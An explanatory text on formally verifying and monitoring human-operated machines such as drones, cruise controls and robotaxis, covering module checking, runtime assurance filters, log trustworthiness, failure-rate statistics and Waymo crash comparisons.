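Kupferman and Vardi's *Robust Satisfaction* uses a cash machine to illustrate the problem. The machine waits for a customer, reads whether the customer wants to deposit or withdraw money, takes or gives it, and returns to waiting. The claim is that the machine can always get money eventually. In computation tree logic (CTL), a common language for requirements on trees, this is written AG EF *get*. AG means "at every point on every path", and EF means "there is some path on which this eventually happens".

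If the verifier looks at the machine alone, with every choice open, the claim that a deposit is always possible is true, because a depositor could always come next. But if every customer in the line only wants to withdraw, no path leads to a deposit, and the claim is false. The customers have removed the branch that made it true. Removing branches can make a possibility claim false in this way, although it can never break a requirement that holds on every path.

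The same happens with the drone. In the full tree, some branch always leads back inside, because the next command might be "back". But if the pilot sends "forward" once and "hold" from then on, only one path remains (inside, edge, edge, edge and so on), and the drone never returns inside after reaching the edge.

Module checking is a method for verifying a system when the people around it may do anything. Kupferman, Vardi and Wolper (2001), in *Module checking*, argue that a correct check of an open system has to consider arbitrary environments. In this method, an environment *E* is a rule that determines, after each history, which of the next branches stay open. The verifier cuts the closed branches from the tree of the system *M*'s possible behaviours, and the tree that remains is written *M* ◁ *E*. The system satisfies a requirement φ if and only if *M* ◁ *E* satisfies φ for every environment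 *E* that always leaves at least one branch open.

The drone fails this test for "there is always a way back inside", even though a pilot who keeps sending "hold" could presumably change course. *On the Complexity of ATL and ATL\* Module Checking* (2017) helps to explain why. Module checking treats the environment's strategy as irrevocable, so a pilot who has ruled out "back" has ruled it out for the whole flight. Alternating-time temporal logic (ATL), a language for describing what agents can bring about, does not treat strategies this way. In ATL, a verifier can ask at each point whether the pilot has a strategy that would bring the drone inside, whatever the pilot has done so far, and for this drone the answer is always yes.

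The manufacturer's probable meaning can also be expressed more simply: whenever "back" arrives, the drone is inside one step later. This requirement is universal, and the "back" column in the table proves it for every operator, although the proof does not cover a "back" that the radio fails to deliver.

#### How hard is the check?

For requirements that apply to each trace separately, Kupferman, Vardi and Wolper prove that module checking gives the same answer as ordinary model checking, in which software explores every reachable state of a model. Module checking is much harder for requirements on trees. It is EXPTIME-complete for CTL, meaning roughly that the time needed can grow exponentially with the size of the input, and harder still for the richer language CTL*. They also report that existing tools work correctly, or need only easy adjustments, for the most common requirements, including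 claims that something is possible or always possible.

People also cannot see everything inside the machine. In *Module Checking Revisited*, Kupferman and Vardi require the environment to behave in the same way whenever two situations look the same to it. If the pilot cannot see the battery level, the verifier can leave out a pilot who withholds "back" only when the battery is low. This restriction makes the check slower. The time grows exponentially only with the size of the requirement when everything is visible, but hidden variables make it grow exponentially with the size of the system as well. For universal requirements, hidden variables make no difference.

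People also have hidden states. A customer at the cash machine may have decided to deposit or withdraw before reaching the front of the line, so two situations that look identical to the machine can have different futures. In module checking, the environment can only remove branches, but this customer adds a distinction that the machine alone does not have. *Robust Satisfaction* also allows for such environments. Kupferman and Vardi show that some claims that pass module checking fail in these environments, but only claims that mix possibility with universal requirements are affected.

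### Verifying what the machine chooses

The three-zone drone makes no decisions of its own. For systems that do, Fisher, Dennis and Webster (2013) propose in *Verifying Autonomous Systems* to separate the decision-making software, the "agent", from the parts that steer and sense. They then model check the agent in an unrestricted environment, which represents everything outside the agent, including the real world. An operator's message is an input like any other and may or may not arrive.

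The agent must be a program with explicit beliefs, goals and plans. A belief here is a stored statement such as "clearance received", which may be false. The check is feasible because such agents rarely use exact sensor values. Other software compares each value with a threshold and passes the agent a yes or no, so the model checker can try every combination of these answers.

Dennis, in a separate paper also called *Verifying Autonomous Systems*, gives a small example. A robot has two plans, to stop if it believes there is an obstacle and to follow a path if it believes there is a path. It can hold either belief, both or neither, which gives four combinations. If the programmer has given the plans the wrong priorities, the robot fails in only one of the four, when it detects both an obstacle and a path and keeps going. Dennis reports that the errors the method finds are typically of this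 kind, where several things happen at once.

Fisher and colleagues prove that the agent makes acceptable choices given what it believes, but not that the results are acceptable. For example, they verify that a rescue robot searching a disaster area believes it can leave only if it believes that it has found a person or that the area is empty. The robot may still leave behind a survivor whom its sensors missed under the rubble. To prove that the area really is empty, the verifier has to assume that the sensors work.

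They also checked an agent for an unmanned aircraft against three of the UK's Rules of the Air. One rule forbids an aircraft to taxi without permission. They checked that whenever the agent believes it is taxiing, it also believes that clearance has been given. A verifier could prove the same about the surveillance drone's take-off authorisation. If someone forges the authorisation, the drone takes off falsely believing it is authorised, and the proved statement remains true.

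The unrestricted environment also exposed mistakes in how an agent handled human commands. The agent controlled a satellite that had to return to its path after a broken fuel line knocked it off course. If a command to move elsewhere arrived during the repair, the agent could try to send the satellite to two places at once. A tester who assumed that ground control would wait for the repair to finish would probably have missed this.

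Fisher and colleagues contrast their approach with aircraft certification, which usually assumes that a pilot with the right information will act to keep the aircraft safe, and rarely examines that assumption. Their method doesn't need to assume this of the agent, because they can inspect its program. It also needs no assumptions about the people who send the agent messages, as long as the requirement holds for every possible message.

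#### A cruise control with and without an override

Dennis also gives an example of how much a safeguard can matter to a proof. A cruise control receives four yes-or-no inputs: whether it is safe to accelerate, whether the car is at its speed limit, whether the driver is braking, and whether the driver is accelerating. There are therefore 16 possible combinations each time the car acts. The requirement is that once the car has believed it is safe, it will always eventually either believe so again or believe that it is braking.

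| Version of the software | Driver may do anything | Driver accelerates only when safe and never presses both pedals |
|---|---|---|
| Can override an unsafe acceleration | Requirement holds (4,906 states, about 32 minutes) | Requirement holds (1,677 states, about 8 minutes) |
| Cannot override the driver | Requirement fails | Requirement holds |

Assuming a careful driver cut the checking time to about a quarter. It also changed the result for the version without the override from fail to pass. That pass is a contract, a guarantee that holds only if the driver behaves as assumed. Dennis then ran this version in a motorway simulation where the driver could accelerate at will, and a monitor reported that the driver had broken the assumption. With the override, the developers get a guarantee for every driver, but it takes 24 more minutes of computing and the car sometimes overrides the driver.

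### Overriding unsafe commands

Runtime assurance applies the idea of the geofence block to real machines whose normal controller is too complex to verify. A simpler, verified component checks each command and overrides those that would make the machine unsafe. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2021) describes a case in which the normal controller was a person. In May 2016, an F-16 student pilot passed out in a turn at nearly nine times the force of gravity. The aircraft fell from over 17,000 feet to below 8,000 in less than ten seconds. An automatic system then rolled the wings level and pulled up, less than 3,000 feet above the ground.

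One common design is the Simplex filter. *A Universal Framework for Generalized Run Time Assurance with JAX Automatic Differentiation* (2022) expresses it as a rule with two cases. Let *u*<sub>des</sub> be the command that the pilot or main controller issues, *u*<sub>b</sub> a backup command, and *u*<sub>act</sub> the command that reaches the machine.

- If the predicted state after *u*<sub>des</sub> is in the safe set, then *u*<sub>act</sub> = *u*<sub>des</sub>.
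- Otherwise, *u*<sub>act</sub> = *u*<sub>b</sub>.

For the three-zone drone, the safe set is the inside and the edge, and the backup command is "hold". If the pilot sends "forward", the drone carries out the command when it is inside but holds when it is at the edge.

According to Hobbs and colleagues, a filter whose output is always verifiably safe guarantees that the whole system is safe for all time, whatever the main controller does. An organisation can therefore replace a pilot with another pilot or a neural network without repeating the safety proof. Hobbs and colleagues add that the filter does not remove the need for some confidence in the main controller.

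#### What the filter costs

The filter's drawback is that it overrides some commands before anyone has broken a rule. It has to, because the rules allow some states from which the machine can no longer avoid breaking them. Hobbs and colleagues use the example of a car two feet from a wall at 100 miles per hour. The car has not hit anything, so its state is still allowed, but it can no longer stop in time. The filter has to intervene earlier, while the car is still in the safe set, the smaller set of states from which it can stay within the rules.

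Suppose the surveillance drone flies at 20 metres per second and can slow down by 4 metres per second every second. Its stopping distance is 20² ÷ (2 × 4) = 50 metres. If the filter checks commands every half second, the drone may travel another 10 metres before braking begins, so at full speed the filter has to intervene 60 metres before the boundary. A pilot therefore cannot pass a target 30 metres inside the boundary at that speed, although no rule forbids it. At 5 metres per second, the drone needs less than 6 metres.

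A cruder filter might apply the 60-metre margin at every speed. If the permitted area were a square with one-kilometre sides, the drone could use only an inner square with 880-metre sides, losing about 23% of the area. A better filter can restrict the drone less, for instance by taking speed into account or by changing the command as little as possible. Hobbs and colleagues describe filters that make the smallest possible change, which might slow the drone down where a Simplex filter would switch to the backup command. Any filter must still restrict the drone somewhat, because the drone cannot stop instantly.

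Blocking a command can also be unsafe. A drone might need to cross the boundary briefly to avoid a collision, and a strict geofence would stop it from crossing. The developers could also require the filter to keep the drone clear of other aircraft, but then they would have to decide which requirement takes priority when the drone cannot meet both.

*Mission-Level Runtime Assurance Framework for Autonomous Driving* (2026) extends the checks to the mission as a whole. It notes that most filters deal with immediate dangers such as collisions or leaving the road, while its own framework checks whether a high-level command still lets the vehicle reach its checkpoints, avoid restricted regions and stay within its remaining budget. For the drone, that budget could be battery charge. If the drone has 12 minutes of charge and is 8 minutes from home, an order to circle for 5 minutes breaks no geofence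 rule but leaves too little charge for the return. A filter that rejects this order enforces the safety property "the drone always has enough charge to return", which a verifier can prove for every operator. The filter also blocks more commands, including one from a pilot who would knowingly sacrifice the drone to finish an urgent search.

All of these guarantees depend on the engineers' model of the machine's movements. Hobbs and colleagues warn that the guarantees no longer hold when the real system differs significantly from the model, and suggest building the uncertainty into the model. Farrell and colleagues report that requirements for a robot that grasps space debris appeared satisfactory in simulation, but tests on a physical robot revealed hardware limitations.

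### When people change the safeguard

The trace-inclusion argument assumes that people affect the machine only by sending commands through the interface, and that *M* is the same machine in the proof and in use. But besides flying a drone, an organisation's staff load boundaries, install updates and decide whether the geofence is switched on.

Configuration is the most ordinary of these. The planner's typing error in the earlier example does not invalidate the proof, because the proof covers only the stored boundary.

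Updates can remove a safeguard altogether. DJI (2025), a Chinese drone manufacturer, announced that from 13 January its flight apps in the United States would display former restricted (no-fly) zones as "enhanced warning zones". Engadget's *DJI will no longer block US users from flying drones in restricted areas* reported that the app would warn users about these areas but no longer stop them from flying there. Operators install the change by connecting the app to the internet and clicking "Update". DJI began making similar changes in several European countries in January 2024.

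In terms of the three-zone drone, DJI replaced the block at the edge with a warning. A proof of "never outside" still holds for the old version, but in the new one any pilot can follow the two-command trace that leads outside. Nobody hacked the drones and no component failed. DJI had introduced the geofence in 2013 as a voluntary feature, and it justified the change by saying that operators bear final responsibility. The change also helps pilots with official permission to enter a zone, who no longer have to get past a block.

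Finally, people can switch a safeguard off, or something can stop it from running. *Restart-Based Fault-Tolerance* (2017) points out that a Simplex design is safe only if the safety controller and the component that chooses between the controllers run correctly in every control cycle. The original design protects against faults in the complex controller but not against failure of the safeguard itself. One defence is separation, as in a proposed inspection robot for nuclear plants, described by Farrell and colleagues, whose safety system has to be physically separate from and independent of the control system. A technician who updates the robot's navigation software is then less likely to disable the safety system by accident, although an authorised person could still do so deliberately.

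People can also bypass the interface physically. Someone could drive the drone across the boundary in a truck, or feed it a false GPS signal so that it computes a position inside its area when it is outside.

The verifier can deal with part of this by widening the interface to count "load a boundary", "install an update" and "disable the geofence" as commands, which the unrestricted operator may then send too. "Never outside" then fails in three steps (disable, "forward", "forward"), and the verifier can report that the requirement depends on who can disable the geofence. Engineers might respond by making the drone refuse all three changes in flight and accept them on the ground only with digital signatures from two officers.

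With such a lock, the verifier can prove the weaker claim that, whatever an operator without the officers' signing keys does, the drone never leaves an area that two officers have signed, unless they have also signed an update or an order to disable the geofence. The proof assumes that nobody can tamper with the lock. Both officers could still sign the boundary with the planner's typing error in it. To rule that out, the verifier would need a contract under which the officers compare the coordinates with the official map before they sign.

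## What can be established by watching and testing the system from outside?

A proof applies to a model of the machine, but a verifier can also watch the machine itself operate in real weather and with its real staff, without modelling either. The verifier sees only the runs that happen. A monitor checks those runs against a requirement, and statistics on many runs give an estimate of how often something goes wrong.

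### What a monitor can decide

A monitor is a program, or a person with a checklist, that reads a trace event by event and reports whether the trace meets a requirement. The monitor has only the events so far, so it can give a final answer only when no later event could change that answer.

The requirement that the drone never leaves its permitted area is a safety property. If the drone crosses the boundary at 10:22, nothing that happens afterwards can undo the violation. While the drone is still flying inside the boundary, the monitor can report only that it has not left yet. Once the drone has landed, the monitor can confirm that it met the requirement on that flight, but not that it will on later ones.

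A monitor can confirm an eventual-progress requirement such as "the drone eventually returns" as soon as the drone lands at its base. It can never report a violation, because a drone that has been away for six hours might come back in the seventh. For a unit that keeps flying, a monitor can neither confirm "every flight is eventually reviewed" nor find it violated, because there is always another flight to review and an analyst may still review an old one tomorrow.

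"An analyst signs off every flight within 24 hours of landing" is a safety property because it sets a deadline, so the monitor can report a violation as soon as 24 hours have passed without a sign-off. But someone has to choose the deadline, and a tight one may encourage analysts to sign off without looking.

Monitoring cannot establish what a system would do in situations that don't occur while it is being watched. If no pilot sends "back" during a thousand flights, the logs contain no evidence about whether the drone would have obeyed. A tester can find out by sending the command.

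Some requirements apply to a set of runs as a whole, such as the rule that similar mortgage applicants should get the same decision. The computer scientists Michael Clarkson and Fred Schneider call these hyperproperties. Checking each run separately is enough to judge an ordinary property but not a hyperproperty.

Suppose the number of images a police force takes per square kilometre may differ by no more than 10% between similar districts. One flight takes 400 per square kilometre over one district, and another takes 250 over a similar district. A monitor can detect this violation only by comparing the two flights' logs, so it has to keep old logs. An auditor who receives logs from only one police unit cannot discover that another unit treats its districts differently.

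| Requirement | Can a monitor confirm it? | Can a monitor find a violation? |
|---|---|---|
| The drone never leaves its area | Only for flights that have ended | Yes, at the first crossing |
| The drone eventually returns from this flight | Yes, when it lands at base | No |
| Every flight is eventually reviewed | Not while flights continue | No |
| An analyst reviews every flight within 24 hours | Not while flights continue | Yes, when a deadline passes |
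| Similar districts get similar coverage | Not while flights continue | Yes, by comparing two flights |

For some hyperproperties, no finite collection of logs can show a violation. For example, a unit might want to prevent people on the ground from working out which building the drone is watching by observing its path. This requires that for every possible flight, there is another possible flight with the same path and a different target. Even if the logs don't contain that second flight, it may still be possible. A finite collection of logs also can't show a violation of a limit on the long-run average time between landing and review, because later flights can always bring the average back down.

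### Can the verifier trust the log?

The verdict of a monitor that reads a log after landing applies to the flight only if the log is complete and accurate. Suppose the drone flies at up to 20 metres per second and records its position every ten seconds. It can travel 200 metres between records, which is enough to cut across the corner of a restricted zone without the log showing it. The verifier can allow for this by requiring every recorded position to be more than 100 metres from the zone, because the drone could not then have reached the zone and its next recorded position within ten seconds.

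A missing position record may hide a violation, while a missing authorisation record makes a lawful flight look unauthorised. Wrong clocks can cause errors too. In the earlier example, the officer's authorisation was recorded at 09:55 and the drone took off at 10:00. If the clock on the officer's terminal was six minutes slow, the officer actually authorised the flight at 10:01, after take-off.

The organisation under examination often keeps the log and may have a reason to change it. To make changes detectable, each record can include a cryptographic fingerprint, a short code computed from the contents of the previous record, so that altering an old record breaks the chain of fingerprints. Someone who controls the whole log could recompute the chain, so an outsider should hold copies of the fingerprints. The fingerprints do not help if the original entry was false, as when someone feeds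 a drone a false GPS signal. To detect that, the verifier needs an independent source such as a radar track.

US robotaxi records show how incomplete a log can be in practice. Since 2021, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal road safety regulator, has required companies to report crashes involving automated vehicles. Each report combines coded fields with a narrative that the company writes. Jang (2026), in *Where ADS Crashes Differ*, a preprint, used a language model to judge from the narratives whether a reasonable person would have reported each crash to the police. Many narratives left out facts that the coded fields contained:

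- Of 241 crashes with a recorded injury, the model judged 18 (7.5%) not reportable because the narrative did not mention the injury.
- Of 112 crashes in which an airbag deployed, it made the same mistake for 20 (17.9%) because the narrative did not mention the airbag.
- Of 512 crashes for which the record named a police agency, it judged 237 (46.3%) not reportable because the narrative did not mention the police.

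These figures are minimums for the omissions, because a narrative can leave out an injury and still describe a crash that sounds reportable. The wording also affected who appeared to have hit whom. In 26 crashes, the coded contact areas showed that the automated vehicle had struck the other party, but the model's classification of the narrative matched this in only seven.

A company may also withhold important information. In 2023, a Cruise robotaxi dragged a pedestrian whom another vehicle had thrown into its path. *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026) cites a consent order that NHTSA announced in 2024 because Cruise had not fully reported a crash involving a pedestrian. A monitor that relied on the company's report would have had an incomplete trace.

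Even a complete record of a system's actions may not show why it acted, and *Towards a Framework for Certification of Reliable Autonomous Systems* points out that certifiers sometimes need to know this. A car may break the speed limit because it has a wrong belief about the limit, or because it has concluded that speeding is the only way to avoid an accident. The speed log could be identical in both cases. To tell them apart, a verifier has to ask the manufacturer to log the car's beliefs as well as its actions, which means looking further inside the machine.

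### Monitoring the assumptions behind a proof

A monitor can also check what people send to the machine. One version of the cruise control in the previous section could not override the driver, and its proof assumed that the driver accelerates only when it is safe and never presses both pedals at once. Ferrando, Dennis and colleagues (2018), in *Verifying and Validating Autonomous Systems*, built a monitor that detects when such an assumption fails.

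Ferrando and colleagues write the assumption as a "trace expression", a formula that defines which sequences of events are allowed. They generate both the model of the driver and surroundings for the proof and the monitor for the running car from this formula. Because they write the assumption only once, the two versions are less likely to differ. They have not yet proved that the generated model always matches the formula.

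The monitor tracks which events are currently allowed. It checks each event as it arrives, updating its state if the event is allowed and reporting an error if it is not. For example, once the car no longer has the belief that it is safe to accelerate, the event "driver accelerates" is forbidden until that belief returns.

This constraint also works in reverse, forbidding the event "no longer safe" while the driver is accelerating. If another car cuts in at that moment, the monitor will report a violation even though the driver has done nothing new. The assumption is therefore partly about what happens on the road, although it sounds like a rule for the driver.

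When the driver in the motorway simulation accelerated in unsafe conditions, the monitor logged an error at that moment. Ferrando and colleagues say the car is then in an "unverified state", meaning that the proof no longer covers the car's behaviour. The car may still be safe, since a driver might press both pedals without causing a crash. They have not worked out how to separate dangerous violations from harmless ones.

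During testing, developers can respond to a violation by revising the assumption and repeating the proof. After deployment, Ferrando and colleagues suggest handing control to a human or a failsafe system, or having the system reason about whether it is still safe. Handing over to a human makes little sense in the cruise control example, because the driver has just caused the problem. *Towards a Holistic Approach to Verification and Validation of Autonomous Cognitive Systems* (Ferrando, Dennis and colleagues, 2021) describes a later version of the work, which adds a simpler language for writing assumptions and a second case study on a simulated Mars rover.

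A verifier might prove that the surveillance drone gets home if the pilot sends "back" within five minutes of a low-battery alert. Suppose the alert comes with 15 minutes of charge left and the flight home takes eight. If the pilot stays silent, the monitor reports a violation of the five-minute assumption when ten minutes of charge remain, which is enough for an automatic return. With a ten-minute limit, the monitor would report the violation when five minutes remained, and the drone could not get home. The verifier therefore has to set a limit short enough to leave time for a fallback.

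The monitor does not need the reason for the pilot's silence, but it can check only assumptions about events that appear in the trace. Two officers' signatures on a boundary, for example, do not show whether the officers compared it with the official map before signing.

### How much does a clean record prove?

Suppose a drone completes *n* flights without a failure. Each flight has the same unknown probability *p* of failing, and the flights are independent of each other. The probability that all *n* succeed is (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup>. To find the largest failure rate that is still reasonably compatible with the clean record, the verifier sets this probability to 5%:

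1. (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup> = 0.05
2. *n* × ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3
3. *p* ≈ 3/*n*, because ln(1 − *p*) is close to −*p* when *p* is small

After 1,000 flights without a failure, the upper bound on the failure rate is 3/1,000, or 0.3%, with 95% confidence. This means that if the true rate were higher than 0.3%, there would have been less than a 5% chance of seeing no failures in 1,000 flights. It does not mean that the failure rate has a 95% probability of being below 0.3%, which would also depend on how likely different rates seemed before the flights.

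Low failure rates take a long time to demonstrate. To show that fewer than 1 flight in 100,000 fails, a unit needs about 300,000 flights without a failure, which would take 82 years at ten flights a day. A single failure in *n* flights raises the upper bound on the failure rate from 3/*n* to about 4.7/*n*. For 1,000 flights, that is an increase from 0.3% to about 0.47%.

A flight counts as a trial only if it exercises the function being verified. If the drone approached its boundary on only 12 of the 1,000 flights, the geofence has had 12 trials, and the exact formula gives an upper bound of 22% on its failure rate. (The 3/*n* approximation, which is less accurate for small *n*, gives 25%.) The other 988 flights are evidence about the engine, battery and navigation, but not about the geofence.

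A tester can order the drone to the boundary 1,000 times. If the geofence never fails, this lowers the upper bound on its failure rate to 0.3%. Staged trials are less informative about people, because a pilot who knows about the test will probably pay more attention than usual.

The formula also assumes that flights are independent and that *p* stays the same. A thousand flights that all use the same wrong map are closer to one trial than to a thousand. A software update can change *p*, so strictly the count of flights starts again after each update. The same applies when the organisation changes its staff or their workload, but a verifier who treats the people as a black box may not know about those changes.

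### What does a failure rate hide?

A hazard is a situation that will end in failure unless someone steps in. If hazards arise on a share *h* of flights and people catch a share *r* of those hazards, the observed failure rate is *h*(1 − *r*).

If hazards arise on 1% of flights and the pilot catches 90% of them, 0.1% of flights fail. If the organisation then gives each pilot five drones to supervise instead of one, and the pilots catch only half of the hazards, the failure rate rises to 0.5%, although the machine is the same.

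| Hazard rate (*h*) | Share caught (*r*) | Failure rate, *h*(1 − *r*) |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 90% | 0.1% |
| 0.2% | 50% | 0.1% |
| 0.1% | 0% | 0.1% |
| 1% | 50% | 0.5% |

A verifier who sees only failures cannot tell a hazardous drone with attentive pilots from a much safer drone with no help. If the first drone develops a hazard on 1% of flights and its pilots catch 90% of them, it fails on 0.1% of flights, the same rate as an unaided drone that develops a hazard on 0.1% of flights. The failure rate can also hide an improvement. If the manufacturer of the first drone cuts hazards to 0.2% of flights, and the pilots respond by paying less attention and catch only 50%, the drone still fails on 0.1% of flights.

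A change in workload also affects the 3/*n* bound. At a true failure rate of 0.1%, a unit has a 37% chance of completing 1,000 flights without a failure, so a verifier could easily see no failures and report an upper bound of 0.3%. If a heavier workload then raises the failure rate to 0.5%, the true rate is above the reported bound, even though the verifier calculated that bound correctly for the old workload.

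Counting interventions helps the verifier estimate *h*, the share of flights with a hazard, and *r*, the share of hazards that people catch. It requires no model of the people as long as each intervention appears at the interface. Suppose the log for 10,000 flights contains 90 interventions and ten failures. If every intervention prevented a failure, there were 100 hazards, so *h* is 1% and *r* is 90%. But pilots also step in when nothing would have gone wrong. If only 40 of the 90 interventions were necessary, there were 50 hazards, so *h* is 0.5% and *r* is 80%. The verifier could replay the flights in a simulator without the interventions to find out which were necessary, but the result would depend on the simulator's accuracy.

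People prevent some failures without leaving any trace at the interface. For example, a planner may notice a mistyped coordinate before uploading it. Even an accurate count of the failures people prevent would apply only to the current workload. The verifier could not infer from it how many hazards the same pilots would catch with five drones each.

### Robotaxi crash rates

Robotaxis have produced enough data to show how much this kind of evidence can establish. According to *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026), the US company Waymo reported 170.7 million miles without a human driver through December 2025 and passed 200 million in February 2026.

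Waymo's own researchers carried out the early comparisons with human drivers. *Comparison of Waymo rider-only crash data to human benchmarks*, by Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues, covered 7.1 million miles up to October 2023. They found that the rate of crashes with a reported injury was 80% lower than the human benchmark, and the rate of police-reported crashes was 55% lower. Their peer-reviewed follow-up, *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks* (2025), covered 56.7 million miles and divided the crashes into 11 types. Its human benchmarks came from state mileage data and police-reported crashes. According to Jang, the largest reduction was in crashes between vehicles at intersections.

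Insurance claims give a similar result. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* describes a comparison over 25.3 million miles, in which Waymo's cars had 88% fewer property-damage claims and 92% fewer bodily-injury claims than the overall driving population. Compared with newer human-driven cars with driver assistance, the reductions were 86% and 90%.

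The newest comparison comes from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), which is independent of Waymo. Teoh and colleagues released it in July 2026 as a preprint submitted to a journal. They used federal crash reports from July 2021 to December 2024 for Phoenix, San Francisco, Los Angeles and Austin. These reports include very minor contacts, which police data on human drivers mostly omit. The three researchers therefore read each crash narrative and judged whether a reasonable person would have reported the crash to the police.

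They counted 64 such crashes in about 50 million driverless miles, including those they judged "maybe" reportable. That is 1.28 per million miles, 68% lower than the rate of 4.06 for human drivers in the same areas (95% confidence interval 60% to 75% lower). The injury crash rate was 81% lower. Waymo's cars hit another vehicle from behind in two crashes, a rate 91% below that of human drivers.

#### How strong is the comparison?

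The judgements about the narratives strongly affect the result. Hughes (2026), in *IIHS Claims Waymos Are Safer Than Human Drivers If You Squint*, complains that crash data on autonomous vehicles are much harder to sort through than data on human drivers. Teoh and colleagues left out 308 of the 372 incidents involving Waymo's driverless cars on public roads because they considered them too minor. If they had counted all 372, Waymo's rate would have been about 7.4 per million miles, well above the human rate. That comparison would be unfair because it would include every minor robotaxi incident but only the human crashes reported to the police.

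To match the human rate, Waymo would have needed about 203 reportable crashes, so Teoh and colleagues would have to have wrongly excluded 139 (45%) of the 308 Waymo incidents they judged not reportable. This seems unlikely, because only 16% of the incidents they excluded across all companies had any recorded police involvement. Adding back the same share of Waymo's excluded driverless incidents would raise its rate to about 2.3 per million miles, which is still 44% below the human rate.

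The mix of cities makes little difference either. Waymo drove a larger share of its miles in San Francisco than human drivers in the comparison did, and human drivers there had relatively few police-reported crashes. Weighting each city's human rate by Waymo's mileage lowers the human benchmark from 4.06 to about 3.84, and Waymo's rate is then 67% below the benchmark instead of 68%.

The estimates for individual cities are less certain. Waymo's crash rate was 76% lower than the human rate in Phoenix, 71% lower in Los Angeles and 35% lower in San Francisco. In Austin it was 3% higher, but that figure is based on only two crashes.

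Other differences are harder to correct for. About 48% of Waymo's crashes happened on roads with speed limits of 25 miles per hour or less, compared with 8% of the human drivers' crashes. No mileage data by speed limit exist, so nobody can tell how much of the overall gap comes from the choice of roads. Human averages also include drunk and distracted drivers, so Teoh and colleagues warn that a crash rate below the human average does not make a deployment "safe".

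Empty cars make the injury figures look better. Of the 64 Waymo crashes, 31 involved a car with nobody inside, so there were fewer people to hurt. Jang estimates that occupancy accounts for about 42% of the apparent difference between automated and human-driven cars in how often a crash causes an injury. Having fewer people at risk benefits the public, as Teoh and colleagues note, but it is not evidence that the cars drive better.

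The studies largely cover the same cars in the same years, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it looks. Teoh and colleagues also took their Waymo mileage from the company's 2025 paper. If Waymo had overstated its miles, both studies would contain the same error. The insurance comparison uses a different record of crashes, so it is the better check on the crash reports.

Fatal crashes are too rare for firm conclusions about how Waymo compares with human drivers. Teoh and colleagues found none in 50 million driverless Waymo miles. The 3/*n* formula, which works for miles as well as flights, gives an upper bound of 0.06 fatal crashes per million miles. The human rate in the study was 0.022, so the data are compatible with Waymo having more than twice the human rate. At the human rate, a fleet would have about a 33% chance of driving 50 million miles without a fatal crash. Waymo would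 need about 136 million miles without one to show at 95% confidence that its rate is lower. It has since driven that far, but the study's count ends in December 2024.

#### The car or the company?

Waymo's cars have no driver, but the company employs remote staff who can assist them. The crash rate therefore measures the cars and the support staff together. Federal records do little to separate the two, since they do not distinguish remote operation, in which a person controls the vehicle directly, from remote assistance. Companies also fill in the forms differently. Jang found that Waymo entered "None" as the operator of its driverless cars, while Cruise entered a remote operator. A researcher who counted only "None" as driverless would get 455 Waymo incidents from 2021 to 2024 and just one from any other company.

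Company practice affects even measures that seem purely physical, such as towing, which crash researchers often use as a sign of serious damage. In Jang's data, which cover several companies, the automated vehicle was the only one to need a tow in 791 crashes, while the other party's vehicle needed one in 159. Damage is unlikely to explain this gap, because the automated vehicle was usually the one hit, often while standing still. Jang attributes the gap to fleet operators towing any car that cannot resume driving itself, however light the damage.

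For a passenger or a city council, it may not matter how much of the safety comes from the cars and how much from the staff, because the combined crash rate is what affects them. Teoh and colleagues could measure that rate without knowing anything about Waymo's control rooms, training or shifts, which is a strength of outcome data.

The formula *h*(1 − *r*) gives a rough idea of how much the staff could matter. The cars alone would have had 1.28 crashes per million miles if the staff prevented none, and 2.56 if they prevented half. The cars alone would have crashed as often as human drivers only if the staff prevented more than 68% of potential crashes. The crash data contain no evidence of the true share.

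That share matters when the company changes how it operates. About 80% of the driverless miles in the IIHS study date from 2024, so the result mainly describes Waymo's software and staffing in that year. Teoh and colleagues caution that it may not apply to new cities or other companies. The result may not even apply to Waymo if each remote worker has to support twice as many cars. Outsiders would learn the effect of that change only from later crashes.

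## What happens when assumptions about people stand in for a model of them?

Some requirements cannot be guaranteed if the operator may do anything, and engineers cannot always add a filter that blocks the dangerous commands. Nobody could prove that an airliner in manual flight stays in the air whatever the pilot does, because the pilot may push the nose down. The usual compromise is a contract like the one for the cruise control. The verifier writes a sentence or two of assumptions about how people will behave, then proves that the machine meets its requirement if those assumptions hold.

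### The assume-guarantee rule

Computer scientists call this method assume-guarantee reasoning. As before, *M* is the machine and *H* is the real people. Let *A* be the assumption about their commands and *G* the guarantee. The rule has two premises and a conclusion:

- Machine premise, ⟨*A*⟩ *M* ⟨*G*⟩: whenever the commands satisfy *A*, the machine satisfies *G*.
- People premise, ⟨true⟩ *H* ⟨*A*⟩: the real people always satisfy *A*, with nothing further assumed.
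- Conclusion, ⟨true⟩ *M* ∥ *H* ⟨*G*⟩: when the machine and the people operate together, *G* holds.

Without its geofence block, the three-zone drone goes outside if the pilot sends "forward" at the edge. *G* is "the drone is never outside", and *A* is "the pilot never sends 'forward' at the edge". Assumption *A* removes one of the six cases the verifier has to check. In the other five, the drone ends up inside or at the edge, so the machine premise is true.

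The people premise is about the pilot, so examining the drone cannot establish it. A verifier who proves only the machine premise has shown that the drone is safe if *A* holds, but a hurried reader may take this to mean that the drone is safe.

*Formalizing and Guaranteeing Human-Robot Interaction*, an article on verifying robots that work with people, points out that the guarantee lapses as soon as someone breaks the assumption. The contract sets no limit on what happens then, so a drone that strays one metre outside its area and one that flies on until its battery is empty can both satisfy it.

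The contract does give the verifier an upper bound on failures. If *G* holds on every flight where *A* holds, the drone can fail only on flights where *A* does not hold. So if pilots send "forward" at the edge on one flight in 200, at most 0.5% of flights violate *G*. The verifier still has to get the figure of one in 200 by observing pilots.

A contract no longer treats people entirely as a black box, because its assumption *A* is a claim about how they behave. That makes *A* a model of them, though a far cruder one than the formal operator models some researchers build. *A* may also assume more than it seems to. To avoid sending "forward" at the edge, the pilot has to know that the drone is there. If the display lags by two seconds, even a perfectly obedient pilot may break the assumption. The engineers can add a guarantee that the display is up to date, but they still have to assume that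 the pilot reads it.

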